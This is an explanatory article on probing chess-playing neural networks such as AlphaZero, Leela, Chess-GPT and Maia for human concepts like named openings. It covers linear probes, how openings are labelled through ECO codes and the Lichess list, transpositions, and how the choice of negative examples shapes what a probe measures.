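# Probing chess-playing models for named openings and other human concepts

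## What does it mean to probe a chess model for a concept?

Probing tests what information a neural network carries about its input. A researcher gives a trained network examples that people have labelled and records the numbers it computes as it processes them. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from those numbers alone. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the numbers carry information about the label. Since 2021, researchers have probed chess-playing networks for concepts that chess players already have words for, such as a passed pawn, a threat of mate or a pair of bishops.

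An opening is a named way of starting a game, such as the French Defence or the Najdorf Variation of the Sicilian Defence. Openings are an obvious concept to probe for, but no published study appears to have trained a probe to tell named openings apart with the controls needed to support the result. The evidence therefore has to come from related experiments on other concepts, in several quite different chess models.

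### One position, several kinds of input

In the French Defence (1.e4 e6), White moves a pawn to e4 and Black answers with a pawn to e6. Each move by one player is a ply, so the French takes two plies. The result is a position, which consists of the arrangement of the pieces, the side to move, and any rights to castle or capture en passant. Different chess models receive this position in very different forms.

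*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, whose input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids called planes. After 1.e4 e6, the plane for the opponent's pawns has a 1 on e6 and a 0 on e7. Other planes cover the other pieces, castling rights and move counters. The usual input also includes the seven preceding positions, for a total of 119 planes. AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules of chess, and trained on games against itself, without any human games. It chose moves with a tree search that explores possible continuations, and training adjusted the network to predict both the search's choice of move and the result of the game.

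Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero and also learns from self-play. Its newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and they keep a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies one with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a 191-million-parameter successor and reports that Leela, with networks of this design, beat the perennial computer champion Stockfish in several tournaments.

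The 270-million-parameter transformer in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) takes the position as a line of text in a standard notation called FEN. For the French Defence, the line is `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/4p3/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 2`, which the model receives as 77 symbols after padding, followed by a candidate move. The training positions came from 10 million human games on Lichess, but the training targets came from Stockfish 16, which estimated the chance of winning after every legal move. The model plays the move it rates highest, without search, and reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess.

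Chess-GPT reads a game as text, with no board in its input. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained it only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games. For the French Defense, its input is "1.e4 e6".

The Maia models are designed to predict the move a person would play, which is often not the best move. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) took an AlphaZero-style network, removed the search, and trained nine versions on human games, one for each band of player ratings. The latest Maia model, Maia-3, uses the same square-by-square design as the new Leela networks. Monroe and colleagues report that it correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves.

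These differences matter particularly for openings. Chess-GPT's input contains the full sequence of moves, while the searchless transformer's input contains only the current position. AlphaZero's input includes some earlier positions. Ten plies into a game, it goes back to the position after the third ply.

### Activations and the linear probe

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers, its activations for that input, and passes them to the next layer. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose main body has 20 layers, each ending in an 8 × 8 × 256 block of activations, or 16,384 numbers per position. Chess-GPT has 512 activations per layer for every character of the game, and the searchless transformer has 1,024 per layer for every symbol. Ruoss and colleagues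 count 16 layers in the searchless transformer, but *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), which probes the same model, gives 18.

To build a linear probe, a researcher first collects positions and labels each one: 1 if it has the concept, 0 if it lacks it. The researcher runs the model on every position and saves the activations of one layer. The model itself stays frozen from here on. Next comes the fitting. The probe assigns a weight to each activation, adds up the weighted activations and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

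p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z₁ to zₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ the weights and b the constant. Fitting means adjusting the weights and b until p is near 1 for positions that have the concept and near 0 for the rest. With 16,384 weights, a probe could memorise its training positions, so McGrath and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, which pushes most weights to zero. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out positions, which were not used for fitting.

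Suppose a layer had only three activations, and fitting a probe for "this is a French Defence" gave the weights 1.5, −2.0 and 0.4 and the constant −1.0. For a French position with activations 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, the sum is 3.0 − 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80. The probe's answer is "French", because 0.80 is above one half. Four held-out positions, with invented numbers, might come out like this:

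| Held-out position | Activations | Weighted sum | Probability of "French" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.80 | right |
| French | 1.6, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.77 | right |
| Sicilian | 0.2, 1.5, 1.0 | −3.3 | 0.04 | right |
| Caro-Kann | 1.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.52 | wrong |

The probe is right three times out of four. Half the positions are French, so guessing would give 50%. McGrath and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, which gives this probe 0.5. The mistake is plausible because in the Caro-Kann (1.e4 c6), as in the French, Black moves a pawn one square to prepare to challenge the centre.

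Some concepts come in degrees, such as how mobile a side's pieces are. For these, the probe leaves out σ and predicts the concept's value directly. In both cases, the weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a concept vector. Positions with more of the concept tend to have activations further along it.

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so when it succeeds, the chess model must already have put the information into a convenient form. A large neural network used as the probe might work out the answer from raw piece locations, so its success wouldn't show that the chess model had done so. However, a linear probe misses whatever the model encodes nonlinearly. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, call linearity a strong assumption, but one with a surprising amount of empirical support.

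Even a weak probe can score well on a network that hasn't been trained. Karvonen trained probes to predict the contents of each square from Chess-GPT's activations, choosing among 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in two colours). The best probe was right on 99.6% of squares, but the same procedure on a copy of the network with random weights reached 74.7%. Training the network therefore explains about 25 points of the score.

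### Why look for concepts that people have already named?

One practical reason is that a probe needs thousands of labels, and chess players have spent centuries defining things worth labelling, many of which programmers have turned into code. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took many of theirs from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose evaluation adds up hand-written terms for things like king safety and passed pawns. A computer can apply such functions to a hundred thousand positions without a chess expert's help.

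One reason to probe a strong chess network for human concepts is to learn early how hard its decisions will be to explain to people. If nothing inside the network corresponds to anything in human chess, explaining them will be very hard. But a probe only finds concepts that somebody thought to look for, so Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack, and taught some of them to four grandmasters.

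AlphaZero is an interesting case because it learned without human games or another engine's judgements. A network trained on human data may simply have absorbed human concepts from that data. Chess-GPT and Maia learned from human games, in which people who reach a French position go on to play the moves that people usually play in the French. The searchless transformer learned from an engine's judgements, but of positions from human games. If positions that people call French can still be distinguished from others in AlphaZero's activations, something about the game itself probably makes them alike.

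None of these models received opening names in training, so a probe can at most find a grouping of positions that matches the human one. There is some reason to look for such groupings in AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues took the 12 most popular human openings in an online database and found that AlphaZero had discovered each one independently and played it frequently during self-play. But a network can play 1...e6 regularly without grouping the resulting positions together internally.

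### What an opening's name refers to

Most concepts in this literature are properties that anyone can check on the board at any stage of a game, such as whether White has both bishops. An opening's name, however, strictly belongs to a short sequence of moves and the positions along it. The Najdorf, for example, is the ten-ply sequence 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 cxd4 4.Nxd4 Nf6 5.Nc3 a6. Reference works file it and its continuations under ECO codes, a standard classification with 500 entries.

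Psychologists who study chess have treated opening knowledge as the prime example of rote learning. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, class it as knowledge that applies to only one situation, and estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. On this view, recognising the Najdorf depends more on memory than on understanding a principle.

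But players mean more by the name than that. In the French, Black's pawn on e6 tends to shut in the bishop on c8, and Black usually attacks White's pawn centre with ...c5. Pawns move slowly and never backwards, so these features and the plans that go with them last well beyond the memorised moves. There is experimental evidence that players have this kind of knowledge. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave expert players positions from inside and outside the openings they specialised in. In their own openings, the players remembered positions and solved problems about as well as people one standard deviation above them in general skill.

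The looser meaning does not neatly match the names, though. Unrelated openings can lead to the same pawn structure, and one opening can produce games of very different character. The French as a whole has a reputation for solidity, but when the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik chose quiet and aggressive openings for an experiment by McGrath and colleagues, he put the French's Winawer Variation in the aggressive set, along with the Najdorf.

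A probe that scores well on "French Defence" might be detecting a handful of exact positions near the start of the game, or a pawn structure that persists for twenty moves. Which one it detects depends heavily on which positions the researcher labelled.

### Decodable, computed, used

Saying that a model "has" the concept of the French Defence can mean three different things. The weakest is that the label is decodable, so a probe can predict it from the model's activations on held-out positions. A probe's score directly measures only this.

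A stronger claim is that the model computes the label, meaning that it rearranges the information in the input until a weighted sum of activations can pick the label out. This adds no information about the position, because everything in a layer's activations derives from the input, just as decrypting a message makes it legible without adding to it. The count of each side's pieces is decodable at every layer of AlphaZero, but McGrath and colleagues could decode it just as easily from the input planes and from the untrained network, so it is no evidence of computation. Probes for a threat of mate became more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes such threats step by step. The basic way to tell these cases apart is an input baseline, which is the same probe trained on the raw input. Even a clear gain over the baseline leaves some doubt about what the network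 has computed, since the probe may have found something that only correlates with the concept, such as a locked pawn centre instead of the French Defence.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the concept, meaning that the information affects the move it chooses or its evaluation of the position. A probe can decode information from a layer even if nothing later in the model depends on it. Some researchers therefore study the model's output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 paper, measures how the moves favoured at each layer would change the value of various chess concepts, and so which concepts those moves promote. A more direct test is an intervention, in which the researcher alters the activations and checks whether the move changes. If AlphaZero used "French Defence" as a category, weakening that signal in a French position should make typical French moves, such as ...c5,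 less likely. The probe's score cannot show whether AlphaZero uses the category, because the researcher adds the probe and AlphaZero chooses its moves without it.

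## How does a chess position get the name of an opening?

A probe for the French Defence requires thousands of positions labelled "French" or "not French". The board doesn't show these labels, so researchers assign them using a human-compiled list of openings and a rule for matching games or positions to it. Two researchers who choose different lists or rules can give the same position different names without either being wrong.

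### Two lists of openings

The older list comes from the *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings* (ECO), which the Serbian publisher Chess Informant first issued in five volumes between 1974 and 1979. ECO uses codes instead of names. Each code has a letter for the volume, A to E, and a number from 00 to 99. The French is C00 to C19, and the Sicilian is B20 to B99, which includes the Najdorf at B90 to B99.

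These codes help players look up analysis, but they make uneven categories for a probe. B97 covers a single line of the Najdorf, the Poisoned Pawn Variation, which takes 14 plies to reach. A00 covers the 14 of White's 20 possible first moves that don't have their own codes, so its positions share little beyond White's unusual start. Some boundaries also vary between editions of the encyclopaedia. C01, for example, begins either with 1.e4 e6 2.d4 or only after the further moves 2...d5 3.exd5 exd5.

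The free chess site Lichess maintains a larger, open list. Each row of Lichess' *Chess Openings* has an ECO code, an English name, a sequence of moves and the position that the moves lead to. One row has the code B31, the name "Sicilian Defense: Nyezhmetdinov-Rossolimo Attack, Fianchetto Variation, Totsky Attack" and a sequence of eleven plies that ends with 6.Qa4. The name starts with the opening family, before the colon, and then gives the variation and increasingly specific subvariations. The code is much less specific, since B31 already applies after the sixth ply, 3...g6. Many positions can be reached by several move sequences. For these, the row gives a well-known sequence or the most common one in master games, according to the list's code repository, Lichess' *chess openings*.

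The size of the list depends on the version. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) used a version with 3,464 entries, Lichess counted 3,507 in December 2024, and *REPAIR* (Koller, Fürnkranz and Bertram, 2026) counts 3,627 distinct positions. The network in *REPAIR* learns by filling in missing positions from games, and its representations partly group openings by ECO letter. The paper describes B and C as king-pawn openings and D and E as queen-pawn openings. Volume A is more mixed and includes both the English (1.c4) and queen-pawn openings such as the Dutch (1.d4 f5).

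### From a named position to a named game

Each row names one position, so naming a whole game requires a further rule. Lichess suggests starting from the game's final position and stepping back one ply at a time until a position matches one in the list. The game then takes the name in that row. This finds the deepest match, and so the most detailed name. ChessBase's *Openings classification* describes the same procedure for a commercial database program, which has its own list of positions.

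The direction in which a program reads the moves matters when a game passes from one opening to another. The moves 1.e4 d5 make a Scandinavian Defence. After 2.f4, Lichess files the position under the Bird Opening, which normally starts with 1.f4. After 2...e5, it belongs to the Falkbeer Countergambit, a line of the King's Gambit Declined that normally starts with 1.e4 e5 2.f4 d5. The moves 3.exd5 e4 4.d3 then lead to the Falkbeer's Charousek Gambit. A program that reads the moves backwards will call this game a King's Gambit Declined, while one that looked only at the first two plies would call it a Scandinavian.

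### One position, two move orders

The sequences 1.d4 d5 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 Nf6 and 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 d5 reach the same position, which chess players call a transposition. Before Black's third move, the games have different ECO codes, D30 for the Queen's Gambit Declined and E10 for a group of Indian defences. After that move, they share a name if the label depends on the position, but not if it depends on the move sequence.

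The same position can be written down in different ways. The second sequence ends with a pawn advancing two squares, and some software then records a possible en passant capture on d6 even if no white pawn can make it. A program would then treat the two positions as different. Lichess avoids such mismatches by recording en passant only when the capture is legal and by leaving out move counters.

The backward rule can still give one position two names. If two games reach the same position by different moves and the list doesn't contain that position, the program continues back to earlier positions, where the games differ. For example, 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 Nf6 3.e3 e6 4.c3 and 1.c3 Nf6 2.Nf3 d5 3.d4 e6 4.e3 end in the same position, but Lichess has displayed "Colle System" (D05) for the first and "Saragossa Opening" (A00) for the second. The Saragossa is 1.c3, so the second game apparently got its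 name from White's first move. Lichess adds extra entries for common transpositions to make such cases rarer.

Major openings can merge too. The following two games have the same position after 15 plies:

- Caro-Kann Defence: 1.e4 c6 2.d4 d5 3.exd5 cxd5 4.c4 Nf6 5.Nc3 e6 6.Nf3 Bb4 7.Bd3 dxc4 8.Bxc4
- Nimzo-Indian Defence: 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.e3 c5 5.Nf3 d5 6.Bd3 cxd4 7.exd4 dxc4 8.Bxc4

A probe's accuracy is limited if its dataset labels positions by the moves that led to them. Suppose the same position appears 100 times, 70 times with the label "Nimzo-Indian" and 30 times with "Caro-Kann". A model that receives only the position computes the same activations each time, so the probe always gives the same answer and can be right at most 70 times.

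Most of the models in this literature, however, receive more than the position. Chess-GPT and AlphaZero receive some or all of the preceding game, and even the searchless transformer's FEN line includes a counter of plies since the last capture or pawn move. In the Queen's Gambit example, the counter is 2 after 3...Nf6 and 0 after 3...d5, so a probe could in principle use it to tell the move orders apart. A good score on labels that follow the move sequence may therefore show only that the model keeps some trace of how the game began. Labels that follow the position are a better test of whether the model groups positions by their pawn structures and plans.

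### Positions before and after the name applies

The simplest way to get thousands of labelled positions from named games is to give every position the name of its game. For a Najdorf game, this produces bad labels at both the start and the end. The table compares three ways to label positions in a game that follows the Najdorf's ten plies and continues with 6.Be3. That move has no ECO code of its own, so the game stays in B90.

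| Position | Exact match only | Latest match so far | Label of the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1...c5 | B20 | B20 | B90 |
| After 2...d6 | B50 | B50 | B90 |
| After 5.Nc3 | B56 | B56 | B90 |
| After 5...a6 | B90 | B90 | B90 |
| After move 25 | none | B90 | B90 |

If every position gets the label of its whole game, the position after 1...c5 is labeled a Najdorf in this game and a Dragon in a game where Black later plays 5...g6. The two positions are identical, and their labels differ only because of later moves. A probe can therefore learn only how often each variation follows from such positions.

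By move 25, the players may have exchanged queens and several other pieces, and Black's pawns may no longer stand on a6 and d6. Any database would still label the game a Najdorf, but the position may look like one from a different Sicilian, or from no particular opening. A probe may fail on it because the label describes the game's history and has little to do with the current position.

Exact matching avoids both problems but yields few examples. The list used by Koller and colleagues would supply at most 3,627 positions for all openings together, many of them only a ply or two apart. Labelling each position by the latest match so far is a reasonable compromise if the researcher also limits how late in the game a position may come. In the Lichess puzzle collection, for example, only puzzles that start before move 20 have opening tags. No single limit suits every opening, because a locked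 pawn centre in the French can easily last past move 20, while a gambit may lose its character as soon as one side returns the extra pawn.

### Openings inside openings

The Najdorf is a variation of the Sicilian, and the Winawer is a variation of the French. A position after 5...a6 in the Najdorf therefore has at least two correct names, and the Lichess list adds more for its subvariations. If a researcher trains a probe to choose exactly one name from a set that includes both "Sicilian" and "Najdorf", the probe has to treat the two names as mutually exclusive.

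One remedy is to label every position at the same level. Lichess names make this easy, since everything before the colon is the family and everything up to the first comma also includes the variation. At family level, the Najdorf and the Dragon both become "Sicilian Defense". The other remedy is to train a separate yes-or-no probe for each name, so that a Najdorf position is a positive example for both "Sicilian" and "Najdorf". But if the program counts only rows whose full name is "French Defense" as positive examples, every Winawer position becomes a negative example, and the probe will learn to reject some of the most typical French positions.

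The level also determines how serious a mistake looks. If a probe choosing among 500 codes predicts B92 for a B90 position, it has confused two lines of the Najdorf that differ by White's sixth move. Plain accuracy counts this error the same as predicting a code from volume E.

Right after 1.e4 c5, a position is called just "Sicilian Defense" because the players haven't yet chosen a variation. A game that soon leaves the listed lines can also keep that general name for a long time. The name therefore covers both games that might still become a Najdorf and games that no longer can, so "Sicilian without a variation" is a poor negative class for a Najdorf probe.

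### Unrelated openings with the same name

Chess players often name variations after people, and prolific players have several named after them. Wilhelm Steinitz has variations in the French, the Caro-Kann and the Evans Gambit, among others. The German master Siegbert Tarrasch has a variation of the French (1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 3.Nd2, C03 to C09) and a defence to the Queen's Gambit (1.d4 d5 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 c5, D32 to D34). Searching opening names for "Tarrasch" would therefore combine two openings that begin with different first moves.

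A probe might still score well on the combined class by detecting an isolated d-pawn. Black often ends up with one on d5 in the Tarrasch Defence, and can also get one in the French Tarrasch after 3...c5 4.exd5 exd5. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model had a concept of "the Tarrasch". Using the full name or the ECO code avoids the confusion.

Some variations that share a name also share a feature. The Exchange Variations of the French, the Ruy Lopez and the Queen's Gambit Declined all involve an early exchange. But in the French, White exchanges a pair of pawns, while in the Ruy Lopez White trades a bishop for a knight, and the resulting positions have little in common.

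### Names that change over time

Lichess changes existing opening names as well as adding new ones. For example, it renamed 1.e4 e5 2.f4 exf4 3.Bb5, a line in the King's Gambit Accepted, from "Schurig Gambit" to "Schurig Gambit, with Bb5". It did this because each name must have a single shortest sequence of moves, which sometimes requires adding a distinguishing move to the name. Old game files keep the old name, so the same opening can appear under two labels in a dataset that covers several years.

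Siu and Istead faced this problem when preparing the training data for UniMaia, a Leela network with an added text input that lets a user ask for a particular opening. The data came from about 5.2 billion Lichess games from 2013 to 2023. To match the opening names in those games to the current list, Siu and Istead first applied fixed rules to the names and ECO codes. For names that still had no match, they used software that measures text similarity. The method that worked best puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before comparing them, so word order doesn't matter. They resolved the remaining names by hand, searching the history of the Lichess repository for the old name, looking up the moves elsewhere, and checking the result on Lichess's analysis board.

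Matching names by similarity can go wrong when two names differ by only one word. "Sicilian Defense: Najdorf Variation" and "Sicilian Defense: Dragon Variation", for example, share three of their four words. The ECO code can catch this mistake, since the Dragon has its own codes, B70 to B79, but it can't catch a mistake between two subvariations with the same code.

After matching the names, Siu and Istead had to choose the moves for each one, because several sequences can lead to the same named opening. They kept the longest candidate sequence that matched the moves of the actual game. Suppose a name had two entries, one starting 1.d4 d5 and the other 1.d4 Nf6. If the game began 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 d5, the first entry would match for only one ply, so the moves would come from the second. UniMaia's text input kept the historical name, and the sequence came from the matched entry.

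A probing study can avoid most of this work by using a program to replay the moves and look up every position in one fixed version of the list, rather than relying on the name Lichess gave a game in 2014. The researcher should report the version, since a later one may contain a deeper entry and give the same game a more specific name.

### Labels from engine code and from experts

Looking up an opening's name is mechanical, and people agree about which moves make a Najdorf. Most errors in opening labels come from extending a name to positions it doesn't describe. The other human concepts in this literature are labeled in different ways, and their labels have different kinds of errors.

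The Stockfish 8 code behind many of McGrath and colleagues' labels always assigns the same number to the same position, however the game reached it, and can label positions from any stage of the game. But its number for a concept such as king safety may not measure quite what people mean by the term. Stockfish's programmers tuned these values to win games, so a change that improved the engine's play could stay in the code even if a grandmaster would no longer recognise the result as "king safety". Collecting more positions wouldn't fix this mismatch, because it would affect every label. A probe could reach a perfect score by reproducing Stockfish's formula, including the parts that have little to do with the human concept.

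Expert labels can stay closer to how players use the words. The Strategic Test Suite, a public collection for testing chess engines, has 1,500 positions in 15 themes, such as knight outposts and undermining an opponent's pawns. Its compilers filed each position under the theme that its best move illustrates. A position in the outpost set may also contain an open file that matters nearly as much, but it isn't labelled "open file". If a researcher uses the outpost set as negative examples for "open file", some of them will be wrong. With only 100 positions per theme, five doubtful judgements can also change a probe's score on a theme by five percentage points.

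Lichess drew the puzzles in its collection from 600 million analysed games and tagged them with themes automatically, and players' votes refine the tags. Like the themes in the test suite, these tags often describe the moves to come. Koller and colleagues used the theme "back-rank mate" for puzzles whose solution involves such a mate, which may still be several moves away in the position that the network receives. A probe for this theme would have to detect a tactical possibility, whereas a probe for the French could succeed by detecting where the pawns stand.

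## How are positive and negative examples chosen?

After labeling positions, the researcher chooses which ones to train the probe on. The negative examples matter most, because a probe can learn any difference between the two classes that a weighted sum can pick up, even one unrelated to the opening. Two researchers could each report a "Najdorf probe" with 95% accuracy but have measured quite different things if one used endgames as negatives and the other used Dragon positions.

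### Building a Najdorf dataset

After the Najdorf's ten plies (1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 cxd4 4.Nxd4 Nf6 5.Nc3 a6), 30 of the 32 pieces are still on the board. White has a pawn on e4 and no d-pawn, and Black has pawns on d6 and a6 and no c-pawn. For now, we can assume that this is the only kind of positive example.

The easiest negatives to collect are random positions from whole games. Most of them come from the middlegame or endgame, after the players have exchanged several pieces, so a probe for the Najdorf can score well by counting pieces. If three-quarters of the negatives have fewer than 28 pieces, the rule "28 or more means Najdorf" gets every positive and three-quarters of the negatives right, which is 87.5% accuracy on a dataset with equal numbers of each. Counting is easy for a linear probe, which only has to give every piece the same weight. With AlphaZero, the probe may not even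 need to count, since one of the input planes carries the move number. A perfect score would therefore show little more than that the activations separate early positions from late ones and contain enough information about the pawns to rule out the few negatives from other openings.

Taking negatives from other openings after the same ten plies removes the move number as a clue and most of the difference in piece count. The remaining clues are mainly in the pawns. White's missing d-pawn and Black's missing c-pawn are typical of every Open Sicilian, the large group of lines in which White plays d4 and recaptures with the knight. If the negatives are French Defences, Ruy Lopezes and Queen's Gambits, a perfect score would show only that the probe can recognise an Open Sicilian. The probe might give no weight to 5...a6, the move that makes the opening a Najdorf.

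Near-miss negatives share the first nine plies with the Najdorf. Instead of 5...a6, Black plays 5...g6 (the Dragon), 5...Nc6 (the Classical) or 5...e6 (the Scheveningen). Each of these boards differs from the Najdorf only in the a-pawn and the piece Black moved instead. White's pieces, the move number and the side to move are the same. But a probe can still identify the Najdorf from a single square, because only the Najdorf has a black pawn on a6. A perfect score would show only that the activations encode whether that pawn is there, which AlphaZero already receives as a single number in its input.

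So harder negatives don't necessarily make a better dataset. The table below applies three simple rules to a Najdorf position and to one negative of each kind. The Ruy Lopez position arises after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Ba4 Nf6 5.O-O Be7, which is ten plies, the same as the Najdorf.

| Position | Rule: at least 28 pieces | Rule: no white d-pawn and no black c-pawn | Rule: black pawn on a6 |
|---|---|---|---|
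| Najdorf after 5...a6 | Najdorf | Najdorf | Najdorf |
| Rook ending, three kingside pawns each | other | Najdorf (wrong) | other |
| Ruy Lopez after 5...Be7 | Najdorf (wrong) | other | Najdorf (wrong) |
| Dragon after 5...g6 | Najdorf (wrong) | Najdorf (wrong) | other |

A probe trained only on near misses could learn the a6 rule and then misclassify the Ruy Lopez as a Najdorf. Mixing all three kinds of negatives makes each rule fail on some examples, and scoring each kind separately shows which rule the probe may be using. But a probe that combines the two pawn rules still gets every row of the table right while checking only a few squares.

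The position right after 5...a6 is always the same, so a dataset with thousands of different positive examples of the Najdorf has to include later positions, say from ply 10 to ply 24. This makes the task more interesting, because a pawn on a6 is no longer enough to identify the Najdorf. In the Classical, for instance, Black often plays ...a6 two moves later (6.Bg5 e6 7.Qd2 a6), so the probe needs other evidence, such as Black's knight on c6.

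Transpositions also become a problem again in later positions. The moves 5...a6 6.Be2 e6 and 5...e6 6.Be2 a6 lead to the same position, so labelling each game by Black's fifth move would put that position in both classes. Near misses are especially prone to such errors because openings that share nine plies can easily merge again, whereas a Ruy Lopez almost never turns into a Najdorf.

### Near misses in existing datasets

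Schut and colleagues created close pairs by editing positions. To find a concept vector for the presence of a particular piece, such as a queen, they took 100 positions from grandmaster games that had the piece and made 100 negatives by removing it. In held-out pairs, the position with the piece scored higher on the vector 99% of the time at layer 19 of AlphaZero, and about ten examples were often enough to come close to this. Editing leaves the rest of the board unchanged, but removing a piece can also change who is winning. A side whose queen has been removed is usually losing, so a vector for "queen" could partly reflect AlphaZero's evaluation of the position.

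The same edit is possible for the Najdorf. Moving Black's pawn from a6 back to a7 gives the position after 5.Nc3, except that it is White's turn instead of Black's. Real games almost never reach this position, and White's extra move may affect the activations as much as the missing ...a6 does.

For concepts from Stockfish's evaluation, Schut and colleagues used much looser negatives. They scored 30,000 positions, treated the top 5% for each concept as positive, and paired each one with a random position from the remaining 95%. A crowded middlegame with a high king-safety score might therefore be paired with a rook ending, or with a position that scored just below the cutoff. The vectors ranked 76% of held-out pairs correctly at layer 19. The looser negatives may not be the only reason this figure is lower, because king safety is also a harder concept than the presence of a queen.

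*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes a set of factual questions about chess boards, used to train language models. Each type of question has balanced answers and hard negatives, which are negative cases that are easy to mistake for positive ones. Without hard negatives, a model could learn to answer from superficial cues, just as a Najdorf probe could learn to count pieces.

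### The same network, two datasets

The clearest experiment on how much the dataset matters comes from image recognition. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) analysed a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They kept the network and methods the same and changed only the collection of labelled images, using either ADE20k (19,733 images) or Pascal (10,103 images).

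The two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, led to very different conclusions. One method explains a prediction by listing the objects associated with it. For the class "hockey arena", it listed grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method labels individual neurons by what activates them. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels with the two datasets, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

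The result for concept vectors is the most relevant to chess probes. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset and compared their directions. The average similarity was 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the vectors worked reasonably well on their own datasets, ranking a random positive above a random negative more than 85% of the time on average. The researchers suspect that the directions differ because the datasets have different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

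Two vectors with low similarity may still represent the same concept, because a layer has many correlated activations and quite different sets of weights can separate the same examples about equally well. But the experiment makes it risky to speak of "the Najdorf direction" in a network based on one dataset. A researcher could train a second probe with different negatives and test each probe on the other's positions. If both still score well, that is better evidence than either score alone.

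### Human games, self-play games and constructed boards

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probing dataset that resembles the model's training data. For Chess-GPT and the Maia models, this means human games, and for AlphaZero it would mean self-play games.

McGrath and colleagues nevertheless probed AlphaZero on human games. They selected 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive and computed the concept labels and AlphaZero's activations for every position. They used human games because they wanted to compare many versions of the network, saved at different points in training, and AlphaZero's play changes considerably over that time. If they had probed each version on its own games, a rise in a probe's score could have come from the new positions rather than a change in the network. Using the same human games for every version removes this ambiguity, but it also means testing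 AlphaZero on positions it might rarely reach itself.

A fully trained AlphaZero plays deterministically on given hardware, so Schut and colleagues got varied self-play games by starting 1,308 of them from different positions in a list of ECO openings. A researcher could produce many Najdorfs the same way, but would then need self-play games for the negatives too. If the Najdorfs came from AlphaZero and the other openings from people, the probe might learn to recognise AlphaZero's style, such as its tendency to advance its a- and h-pawns.

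Examples can also come from games between chess engines. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* uses 10,000 positions from a collection of 2.5 million games played in computer tournaments. The engines play well, but tournament organisers often have them start from preset openings, so how often the Najdorf occurs may reflect the organisers' choices more than how the engines would open on their own.

Routine filtering can remove the positions an opening probe needs. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training procedure for Maia-2, a single Maia model that covers all player ratings, leaves out the first ten plies of every game and any moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The paper applies the same filter to the games used to train its sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large number of features. This filter removes the defining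 position of the French Defence, which is complete after two plies, and much of what follows. The Najdorf's defining move is the tenth ply, so the position it creates would be the first one kept.

Jiao and colleagues don't report using this filter for their probing dataset, and most of their concepts, such as pins and forks, can arise at any stage of the game. The filter matters more when probing Maia-2 for openings, because the model trained on very few of the early positions where openings get their names. Its activations on those positions may be a poor guide to how it represents more familiar ones.

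#### Constructed boards in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, generated their examples from scratch. They studied AlphaZero-style networks that play Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board, each trying to connect two opposite edges. Hex players learn useful patterns such as the bridge, where two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player fills the other to connect the pieces.

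Lovering and colleagues made positive examples of the bridge by placing it at various locations on an empty board and adding random enemy pieces. They made negative examples by matching the statistics of the positive boards but scattering the pieces that would have formed the bridge. Both classes have similar numbers of pieces, so a probe can't succeed by counting them. They generated 2,500 boards for each of nine patterns, using roughly 2,000 for training and 500 for testing.

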